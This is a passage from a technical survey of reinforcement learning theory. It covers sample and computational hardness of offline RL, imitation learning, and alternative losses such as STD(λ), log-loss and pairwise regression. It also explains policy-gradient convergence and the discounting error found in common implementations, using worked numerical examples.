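plus a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. With unlimited data and a complete class, e is zero and the agent becomes optimal. Delusional bias can't prevent this, because the class contains every label the method produces.

Chen and Jiang prove that the number of samples needed to bring the loss below a fraction δ of the highest possible value is at most proportional to

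C × ln|F| / (δ² (1 − γ)⁴)

where |F| is the number of functions in the class. The number of states doesn't appear, which is the reason for using a function class at all. But the last factor alone is 100 million for γ = 0.99, so the formula is more useful for showing which properties matter than for planning a dataset.

Completeness does hold in some structured problems. In a linear MDP, the rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features: the reward is φ(s, a) · θ and the probability of reaching s′ is φ(s, a) · ψ(s′). The average label is then

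φ(s, a) · [θ + γ Σ ψ(s′) max f(s′, a′)]

with the sum over all next states s′. This is linear in φ for any f, so the class of linear functions of φ is complete. But this is a strong assumption about the environment, which the choice of a flexible model can't make true.

Realizability of Q\* is also enough for state aggregation, a type of model that here assigns one number to each group of state–action pairs. Jiang and Xie describe this result, which is due to Gordon. Least squares sets each number to the average label in its group. Averaging can't increase the largest difference between two sets of labels, so each round still multiplies the largest error relative to Q\* by at most γ. With unlimited data on every pair, the method converges to Q\* even if the class is not complete.

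This also gives a way to choose between two candidate functions when one of them is known to be correct. The method, BVFT, rounds the predictions of both candidates and groups state-action pairs that have the same two rounded predictions. The grouped model can then represent both candidates almost exactly. If each function takes 100 rounded values, there are at most 10,000 groups, even with billions of states. BVFT requires a stronger coverage condition than a finite C.

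### When realizability and coverage are not enough

Fitted Q-iteration got stuck on g, but minimising the Bellman error directly would have found Q\* in the same class, because Q\* matches its own labels exactly while g has an error of 2.5. If the environment is deterministic, coverage and realizability are enough for this method to work.

In a random environment, the data contain individual labels, not their averages. The expected squared difference between f and its individual labels is

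mean of (f − T f)² + variance of the labels around T f

This variance depends on f, unlike the variance of observed returns, so minimising the total can favour a wrong function whose labels vary less. A second regression can estimate the variance so that it can be subtracted, but the second model must be able to represent T f, which is the completeness requirement again.

Chen and Jiang conjectured that no method could avoid such extra requirements. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). For any γ between 1/2 and 1, they construct a family of MDPs with up to S states, two actions and C of at most 16, along with a class of only two functions that satisfies all-policy realizability. Even so, any algorithm that learns from fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) recorded transitions has a loss of at least a constant times 1/(1 − γ)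 in some MDP in the family.

The agent makes one decision that matters. "Safe" leads to a state that pays a known amount forever. "Gamble" leads to a random state from a hidden subset of a large middle layer. From there, the agent moves to X, which pays 1 per step, or to Y, which pays nothing. No policy can reach the rest of the middle layer, but the dataset includes it. Those unreachable states lead to Y or to another state, Z. There are two versions of the problem:

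| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable share of the middle layer | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of all recorded moves that lead to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of all recorded moves that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of gambling, where safe is worth 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The values in the last row are in units of γ²/(1 − γ). Gambling is wrong in version 1 and right in version 2, but the overall shares of moves to X, Y and Z are the same in both. The data leave out rewards from Z because they would reveal whether gambling is right. Leaving Z out doesn't raise C, because no policy reaches Z.

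To tell the versions apart, a learner has to work out which middle states are reachable, which requires seeing the same states more than once. For example, two recorded moves from the same state both lead to X with probability 1/32 in version 1 and 1/16 in version 2. With a trillion middle states, such repeats only become common after around a million samples.

The class can be so small because all middle states have the same value. In version 1, for instance, Z gives a reward of 1/3 per step, so an unreachable state has value 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, the same as a reachable one. But in version 2, labels computed from version 1's Q-function differ between reachable and unreachable states. A class that is complete for every possible hidden subset would need a separate function for each subset, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of states.

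A large action gap doesn't help here, since safe and gamble always differ by 1/8 in the units of the table. An agent that could act in the environment could solve the problem by trying each action a few times and comparing the returns. The difficulty comes only from having limited data, since with enough samples the repeats would identify the right version. The theorem differs in this way from the example with g, where unlimited data didn't help fitted Q-iteration.

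Learning a good policy can still require many samples when the data includes no unreachable states, which ordinary logs of an agent's behaviour would not contain. Foster and colleagues prove this in a second theorem, for data that policies in the same environment could have produced. They replace Z with further layers of the same kind, so that policies reach the informative reward only with exponentially small probability. The number of samples needed then grows either as a power of the number of states or exponentially in C or in 1/(1 − γ).

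Stronger coverage can replace completeness. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later paper with the same main title, cites a result that needs only realizability of Q\* if the data satisfy pushforward concentrability. This condition requires the probability of every transition, including those from states that no policy reaches, to be at most a constant times the next state's share of the data. The first construction violates it because an unreachable state can lead to Z, which has no data of its own.

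### Learning from an expert's actions

A similar question arises in imitation learning, where the agent sees an expert's actions but no rewards and tries to earn as much as the expert. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove that it is enough for the function class to contain the expert's Q-function if the agent can visit states with its own policy and ask the expert what to do there. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the size of the function class and with powers of the episode length, the maximum return and the inverse of the allowed loss. It doesn't depend on the number of states.

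Without such questions, the assumption is too weak. Viano and colleagues construct problems with two decisions per episode, an optimal expert and a class of two functions. In these problems, any method that learns from recorded demonstrations needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states divided by the allowed loss.

They also prove that methods that compute their action probabilities only from functions in the class can do worse than the expert, even with unlimited demonstrations. In a small example, going left from the start leads to state B and going right leads to state C. Every action in B gives a reward of 1. In C, one action gives 1 and the other gives 0, but the demonstrations don't show which, because the expert always goes left. Both first actions have a value of 1 under the expert's Q-function, so an agent that chooses by value alone goes right half the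 time and then has to guess in C. However it guesses, its expected loss is at least 1/4 in one of the two possible environments.

Copying the expert's first action would avoid the problem. The agent needs to know which of two equally good actions leads to states that the data cover, and the Q-function doesn't contain that information. Viano and colleagues show that a value-based method can succeed without asking the expert questions if the expert is optimal and the demonstrations cover the relevant states well enough. They don't consider this coverage easy to get in practice.

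### When computation is the obstacle

An agent can also have all the information it needs and still be unable to find a good policy in a reasonable time. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) studies an assumption between realizability of Q\* and all-policy realizability. It assumes that the Q-function of every policy in a fixed set is linear in d known features. The goal is to earn almost as much as the best policy in the set.

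The agent has a simulator that returns a sampled reward and next state for any state and action it chooses. Even so, getting within 0.05 of the best policy is NP-hard if the policy set consists of the greedy policies for linear functions of a second group of features. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this for every such problem in time polynomial in the number of features in each group and the episode length. This holds even when there are only two actions.

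For softmax policies, Karimi and Tan rely on a stronger assumption, the randomized exponential time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, even randomized algorithms need exponential time to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three terms per clause can be made true by some choice of values for its variables. If the hypothesis holds, getting within some small constant of the best softmax policy takes time roughly exponential in the cube root of d.

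Both proofs translate logical formulas into MDPs so that a good policy gives an assignment satisfying nearly as many clauses as possible. Anyone who has the formula can simulate the MDP, so more data would not remove the difficulty. In Foster and colleagues' problem, by contrast, a small dataset doesn't contain the answer, so a faster computer would not help.

Under all-policy realizability with linear functions, efficient algorithms exist if the agent has a simulator. Karimi and Tan show that efficient algorithms may not exist when the assumption covers only the policies the agent is competing with. An algorithm that improves its policy step by step may pass through policies outside that set, whose values the features may not be able to represent.

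## Other losses and direct policy learning

The guarantees in the previous section require value estimates that are accurate relative to the action gaps, but a greedy agent only needs the best action to have the highest estimate. The agent can instead be trained with an objective that fits something closer to the order of the actions, or it can adjust its policy without fitting values.

### Fitting differences between sibling states

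Weaver and Baxter proposed the algorithm STD(λ) for problems in which every decision leads to one of two possible next states, which they call siblings. STD(λ) works like TD(λ), except that it subtracts the features of the sibling state from the features of the state the agent reached.

In their two-state system, the features are 2 for A and 1 for B, so the difference is +1 when the agent reaches A and −1 when it reaches B. Under the optimal policy, this happens 20% and 80% of the time, and the states are worth 0.64 and 1.44. At λ = 1, the best-fitting weight is therefore

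w = 0.2 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 1.44 ≈ −1.02

The weight is negative, which ranks B above A, whereas fitting the values themselves gave a weight of 0.88. When Weaver and Baxter started STD(λ) at 0.88, the weight moved to about −0.98, as it did from every other starting point. On the acrobot, STD(λ) also chose the better of the two policies the model could express.

They prove that the weights converge for a linear model and a fixed policy. They also prove that, in the two-state system, the greedy policy after training with λ = 1 is no worse than the policy that generated the data. They have no such guarantee for larger problems.

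Even in small problems, "no worse" can mean staying with a bad policy. STD(λ) does not fit the true difference between A and B, which is −0.8. It multiplies each value by how often the agent reaches that state, and this favours the state that the policy already prefers. Baxter and Bartlett's similar system, in which each step in state 2 earns 1, shows the effect at a discount factor of 0.9. Under the wrong policy, the agent spends two thirds of its time in state 1, which is worth 3, and one third in state 2, which is worth 4. The fit is

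w = 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 4 = +2/3

so the agent still prefers state 1.

The result also depends on the level of the rewards. If every reward in this system is lower by 1, the states are worth −4 and −3 under the optimal policy. The fit is then 1/3 × (−4) − 2/3 × (−3) = +2/3, and the agent switches away from the optimal policy. When the policy is right, the fitted difference is sure to have the right sign only if the values are not negative, although Weaver and Baxter write that it always does. Data from a coin-flip policy would avoid both problems, because the two states would get equal weight.

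Differential training, an earlier method by Bertsekas, does fit the true differences. It runs two copies of the system side by side and compares their states, but many of these pairs are never alternatives in a real decision. Weaver and Baxter give an example in which the agent only chooses between A and C, with features 1 and 2. C is better, so the weight should be positive. But the agent spends half its time in a third state, B, which has a feature of 3 and is worth less than C. The pair B and C counts ten times as much as the pair A and C and makes the fitted weight negative for every discount factor. STD(λ) compares only A with C and gets the right sign.

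### Absolute error and cross-entropy

Another option is to keep fitting values but measure the error differently. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) argues that mean absolute error is a better guide to policy loss than mean squared error. As in the previous section, a greedy choice loses at most the error for the best action plus the error for the chosen one. In a one-step problem, the average loss is therefore at most the sum of the two mean absolute errors. The usual bounds replace each with a root mean squared error, which is never smaller and can be much larger. If f is off by 0.5 in one state out of 10,000 and exact elsewhere, the mean absolute error is 0.00005 and the root mean squared error is 0.005.

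Minimising the absolute error on observed returns can lead the agent to choose the wrong action, because it fits the median return instead of the mean. Suppose one action returns 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, while another always returns 0.3. The first has the higher mean, 0.4, but its median is 0, so the agent would choose the second.

Ayoub and colleagues recommend the log-loss, also called binary cross-entropy. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss for predicting x when the return is y is

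y ln(1/x) + (1 − y) ln(1/(1 − x))

Like squared error, the average log-loss is lowest when x is the mean return. But log-loss is much more sensitive to small errors when returns are close to 0 or 1.

In the example their proof uses, a common state always returns 0.995, and a rare state, which comes up 1% of the time, returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model contains two functions. The correct one predicts 0.995 for the common state and 0.5 for the rare one, and the other predicts about 0.962 and 0. Suppose the rare state occurs once in 100 observations and returns 0. The total squared error is 0.25 for the correct function and 0.11 for the wrong one, so least squares picks the wrong one. The log-loss picks the correct one by a margin of about 1.7, because it is sensitive to the predicted shortfall from 1, which is almost eight times as large at 0.962 as at 0.995.

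For any sample size n, a similar example gives least squares a mean absolute error of at least 1/(3√n) with a probability of at least 18%. With the log-loss, the policy loss is at most proportional to

√((1 − v\*)/n) + 1/n

where v\* is the best achievable average return. (The bound also grows with the number of actions and the size of the function class.) If v\* is very close to 1, the first term nearly vanishes, and ten times as much data reduces the bound by almost a factor of ten instead of about three.

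Ayoub and colleagues also analyse a categorical version, which sorts returns into K bins. Ordinary binning discards where a return falls within its bin, so they changed the loss to preserve the mean. With this change, the bound gets worse by a factor of K.

One experiment compared squared error, the log-loss and the categorical loss in fitted Q-iteration on an inverted pendulum. The data came from a random policy, which typically let the pendulum fall after about 6 steps. There were 45 datasets for each of several sizes up to 5,000 steps. Each policy was trained with 50 rounds of fitting, then tested on whether it kept the pendulum up for 3,000 steps. With a smaller set of features, policies trained with the log-loss or the categorical loss failed less often than those trained with squared error. With a larger set, all three performed similarly, although the log-loss needed the least data.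 The categorical loss was sensitive to the choice of bins and to regularization. The experiment covers only one task, with a linear model. A perfect policy exists for that task, which is the case where the theory predicts an advantage.

The theory assumes that the model can represent the true values. With unlimited data, minimising either squared error or log-loss would then recover them, so the advantage is that the agent needs less data. Neither loss fixes the ordering errors from the earlier sections, where the data were already exact. In the example with a poor and a rich state, least squares gave 0.6 + 0.8 × feature. Minimising the absolute error gives 1.5 + 0.5 × feature, and fitting a logistic curve with the log-loss also gives a positive weight on the feature. All three fits make the mistake of ranking left above right in both states.

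### Comparing actions in the same state

Pairwise regression solves that example. In both states, left's feature is 1 higher than right's and its value is 1 lower. Fitting the differences between actions in the same state cancels out the state's level and gives a weight of exactly −1, which ranks right first in both states.

The example satisfies what Lee and colleagues call weak realizability, which means that the expected reward is f(s, a) + b(s), where the model can represent f but need not represent b. Here, f is minus the feature, and b is 3 in the poor state and 9 in the rich one. The first one-state example, with values of 1 and 2, also fits this form, with b = 3. Lee and colleagues' error bound for ordinary regression includes a term for the part of the reward that the model cannot represent. This term remains no matter how much data there is, and it is absent from their bound for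 pairwise regression.

They study choices with an immediate reward, such as picking a response to a prompt. This is the recipe applied to a one-step problem, where the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the expected reward is the Q-function.

In longer problems, the state value plays the role of b, so the model would only need to represent the advantage. But pairwise regression needs returns for at least two actions from the same state. A simulator can supply these, and so can a language model restarted from the same partial answer. A robot's log usually lacks them because the robot rarely returns to exactly the same state. The returns still depend on what the agent does later, so pairwise regression can still learn the wrong policy's values.

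Pairing can also waste information. Lee and colleagues simulated 200 contexts with 8 actions each, where the value depended on which of two kinds of action the agent took. When the data-collecting policy took the rarer kind 2% of the time, about 85% of contexts contained only the common kind, so comparing actions within those contexts could not reveal which kind was better. Ordinary regression led to better choices in every run when b was zero, but pairwise regression did better as b grew. In their language-model experiment, the advantage of pairwise regression was statistically clear only with 64 or more scored responses per prompt.

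Pairwise regression also fails if the model cannot represent the differences. In Qian and Murphy's treatment example, fitting the differences gives the same straight line as ordinary regression, so one patient in six still gets the wrong treatment.

### Anderson's 13 states

Ayoub and colleagues note that directly choosing the policy with the highest observed reward is NP-hard even for fairly simple policy classes, which is one reason to use regression. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the weights of a stochastic policy in small steps, each intended to raise the expected return.

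Anderson (2000), in *Approximating a Policy Can be Easier Than Approximating a Value Function*, compared one such method with Q-learning. The agent starts in state 1 of 13 and has to reach state 13. In states 1 to 4, action A moves it forward and action B moves it back. From state 5 on, their effects are reversed. Each step gives a reward of -1, except that entering states 8, 9 and 10 gives -7, -6 and -5. An attempt ends after 100 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal.

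The optimal policy switches actions once, between states 4 and 5, and a neural network with one hidden unit can represent this. A network for the Q-function also has to represent the sharp changes in cost around states 8 to 10, which takes at least one more unit.

With one hidden unit, Q-learning came close to the optimal return of about −28 by attempt 33,000. The network then ranked the actions correctly but fitted the values of states 8 to 10 badly. By attempt 43,150 it fitted those values well, but its preferred actions in states 5 and 6 had switched, so the agent could no longer get past state 5 and its return fell to about −100. Q-learning kept alternating between these two outcomes. The policy-gradient method, also with one hidden unit, reached about −28 fairly quickly and stayed there.

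A second hidden unit largely solved the problem for Q-learning. Its return stayed close to −28, although after 100,000 attempts it still chose the correct action in state 4 only 60% of the time. Anderson tuned each method separately and warns against general conclusions about which is better. The methods also differed in their training targets as well as in what they represented, since only Q-learning used bootstrapping. Still, it is informative that Q-learning lost the policy just after its values for the low-reward states improved.

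### Why the best policy is stationary

The gradient of the expected return J, without discounting, is

∇J = E[Σ ∇ ln π(a | s) × G]

The sum is over the steps of an episode that follows the current policy π, and G is the return from that step on. The REINFORCE algorithm estimates this directly from episodes. It makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed.

In the first one-state example, left is worth 1, right is worth 2, and the features are 2 and 1. Suppose a softmax policy uses w × feature as each action's score. The probability of going right is p = 1/(1 + e^w), and the expected return is 1 + p. The slope of the return in w is −p(1 − p), which is negative for every w, so gradient ascent always lowers w and makes right more likely. Regression stopped at w = 0.8 because that gives the best fit to the values 1 and 2, but w can keep falling under the policy gradient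 because it doesn't fit those values.

If the gradient is not zero for some policy, a small enough step along it gives a better policy. The best policy the model can represent has no better neighbour, so its gradient must be zero. A softmax policy can only approach a deterministic one, and the gradient shrinks towards zero as it does. Young and Sutton add that with observed returns and suitably shrinking steps, the method cannot cycle or be driven away from the best policy. In their worst-case example, the expected return is 2ρ, where ρ is the probability of going right, so following the exact gradient always increases ρ, whereas regression moved away from the optimal policy in the same problem. On-policy data cause no difficulty here because the gradient formula is an average over exactly those data.

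The policy gradient can also recover from learning the wrong policy's values. In the earlier two-step example, left gives a reward of 1, and right leads to a state where the good action gives 2 and the bad one gives 0. Suppose a softmax policy with separate weights for each state starts by going right half the time and choosing the good action 10% of the time. Going right is then worth only 0.2, so the gradient at first makes going right less likely, but it also makes the good action more likely. With very small exact steps, the probability of going right falls until the good action's probability reaches 50%. By then the probability of going right is about 7%, and it then rises towards 100%.

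If the good action starts at 1% instead, the probability of going right falls to about 2 × 10⁻²¹ before recovering. The exact gradient would eventually raise it, but a real agent would almost certainly never go right again. Young and Sutton mention work by Kakade and Langford showing that on-policy data can make policy gradient learning very slow.

### Local optima and noise

A zero gradient doesn't mean that the policy is the best one. Mei and colleagues tested the softmax policy gradient on the four-action problem from the earlier table, where least squares ranked the action worth 8 above the one worth 9. The policy gradient found the best action. They then assigned the same feature vectors to the actions in another order:

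| True value | Features |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0, −2 |
| 8 | 0, 1 |
| 7 | −1, 0 |
| 6 | 2, 0 |

This time least squares ranked the best action first, but the softmax policy gradient settled on the action worth 8. To switch to the action worth 9, the policy has to change its second weight from positive to negative. As the weight decreases, the actions worth 7 and 6 become more likely and the expected return falls, so the gradient pushes the weight back up.

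Mei and colleagues prove that in one-state problems, the softmax policy gradient reaches the best action from any starting weights if two conditions hold. The first is that some choice of weights ranks all the actions correctly. The second is that each action's feature vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other action's vector. The conditions are not necessary, and neither requires accurate values.

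Conversely, policy gradient can fail even when the model can represent the values exactly. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three actions whose true values are 12, 8 and 4 and whose feature vectors are (8, 0), (2, 5) and (2, 1). Weights of 1.5 and 1 reproduce all three values, so regression solves the problem. But from some starting weights, policy gradient never converges to the action worth 12. If the action worth 4 starts out dominant and the one worth 12 is very unlikely, the updates depend mostly on the difference between the actions worth 4 and 8. They raise the second weight, which makes the action worth 8 more likely and the one worth 12 even less likely.

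Lin and colleagues prove that the method also succeeds with noisy rewards when their ordering and feature conditions hold. With a small enough learning rate, the loss after T steps is at most proportional to 1/T. That rate depends on properties of the problem that the agent doesn't know, but they prove that the method eventually converges with any constant rate. Both sets of results cover only problems with one state.

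The softmax policy gradient can be slow even when it works. On a problem where both methods reached the best action with the same learning rate, Mei and colleagues show 85 steps of the regression-based natural policy gradient and 8.5 million steps of the softmax policy gradient.

Those steps used exact gradients, but a real agent has to estimate them from noisy returns. In the one-state example at w = 0, both actions are equally likely, and a single update is +0.5 after going left and −1 after going right, which averages −0.25. Adding 100 to both rewards would change the single updates to +50.5 and −51 but leave the average at −0.25. The agent would then need about 41,000 episodes, instead of 9, for the random error in its estimate to shrink to the size of that average.

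Subtracting a baseline from the returns reduces this noise. With the average return as the baseline, both updates are exactly −0.25 in either version. A baseline that depends only on the state never changes the average update, so a badly fitted one only leaves more noise. Actor-critic methods often also replace part of the return with the critic's estimates, which reduces noise further and allows learning from single transitions. Young and Sutton consider this a good reason to keep using value functions. But errors in the critic can then change the direction of the update, as in their worst-case example.

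### The discounted update that most programs use

Discounting introduces another error. The gradient of the discounted return multiplies the term for step t by γ^t, because later decisions count for less. Most implementations discount the rewards inside each return but leave out this factor. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) proves that the resulting update is in general not the gradient of any function, and that it can lead to the worst possible policy.

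A small variant of their example uses γ = 0 and a policy that must take action 1 with the same probability in every state. In the first state, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives 0. Both lead to a second state, where action 2 gives an immediate reward of 2, while action 1 gives 0 immediately and 100 one step later. The usual update adds an advantage of 1 for action 1 in the first state and a disadvantage of 2 in the second, so it always makes action 2 more likely. But always taking action 1 gives a return of 1 with discounting and 101 without, compared with 0 and 2 for always taking action 2. The true discounted gradient gives the second state no weight when γ = 0, so following it leads to the better policy.

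Nota and Thomas note that similar failures can occur in long problems with γ = 0.99. In this variant, the failure occurs if the second state comes 100 steps after the first and the reward of 100 arrives 500 steps after that. Raising γ to 0.999 would fix it. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves more generally that, under its assumptions, the error in the normalized gradient shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. Nota and Thomas found the incorrect update in all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO. They acknowledge that the update works well in practice and say that the reason is an open question.

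### Causes that remain

These changes to the objective address different causes of failure:

| Cause | STD(λ) | Log-loss | Pairwise regression | Policy gradient from returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ordering | Sometimes fixed, depending on the policy and reward level | Less likely with limited data | Fixed if the model can fit the differences | No values to misorder, but local optima |
| Wrong policy's values | Remains | Remains | Remains | Can recover, sometimes extremely slowly |
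| Shifting data | Remains | Remains | Harmless if the model can fit the differences | Accounted for |
| Unequal updates | Remains | Remains | Remains | No stored values to become outdated |
| Self-referential targets | Avoided at λ = 1 | Remains with bootstrapping | Remains with bootstrapping | Avoided |

The last column assumes the correct gradient and no critic. The three methods that still fit values need a separate fix for unequal updates, such as the learning-rate correction described earlier.

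The policy gradient formula also assumes that the environment doesn't respond to the policy itself. In Newcomb's problem, following the formula therefore makes the agent more likely to take both boxes, although this lowers its average reward. To find the better policy, the agent would have to try several policies, let the predictor respond to each, and compare their average rewards.
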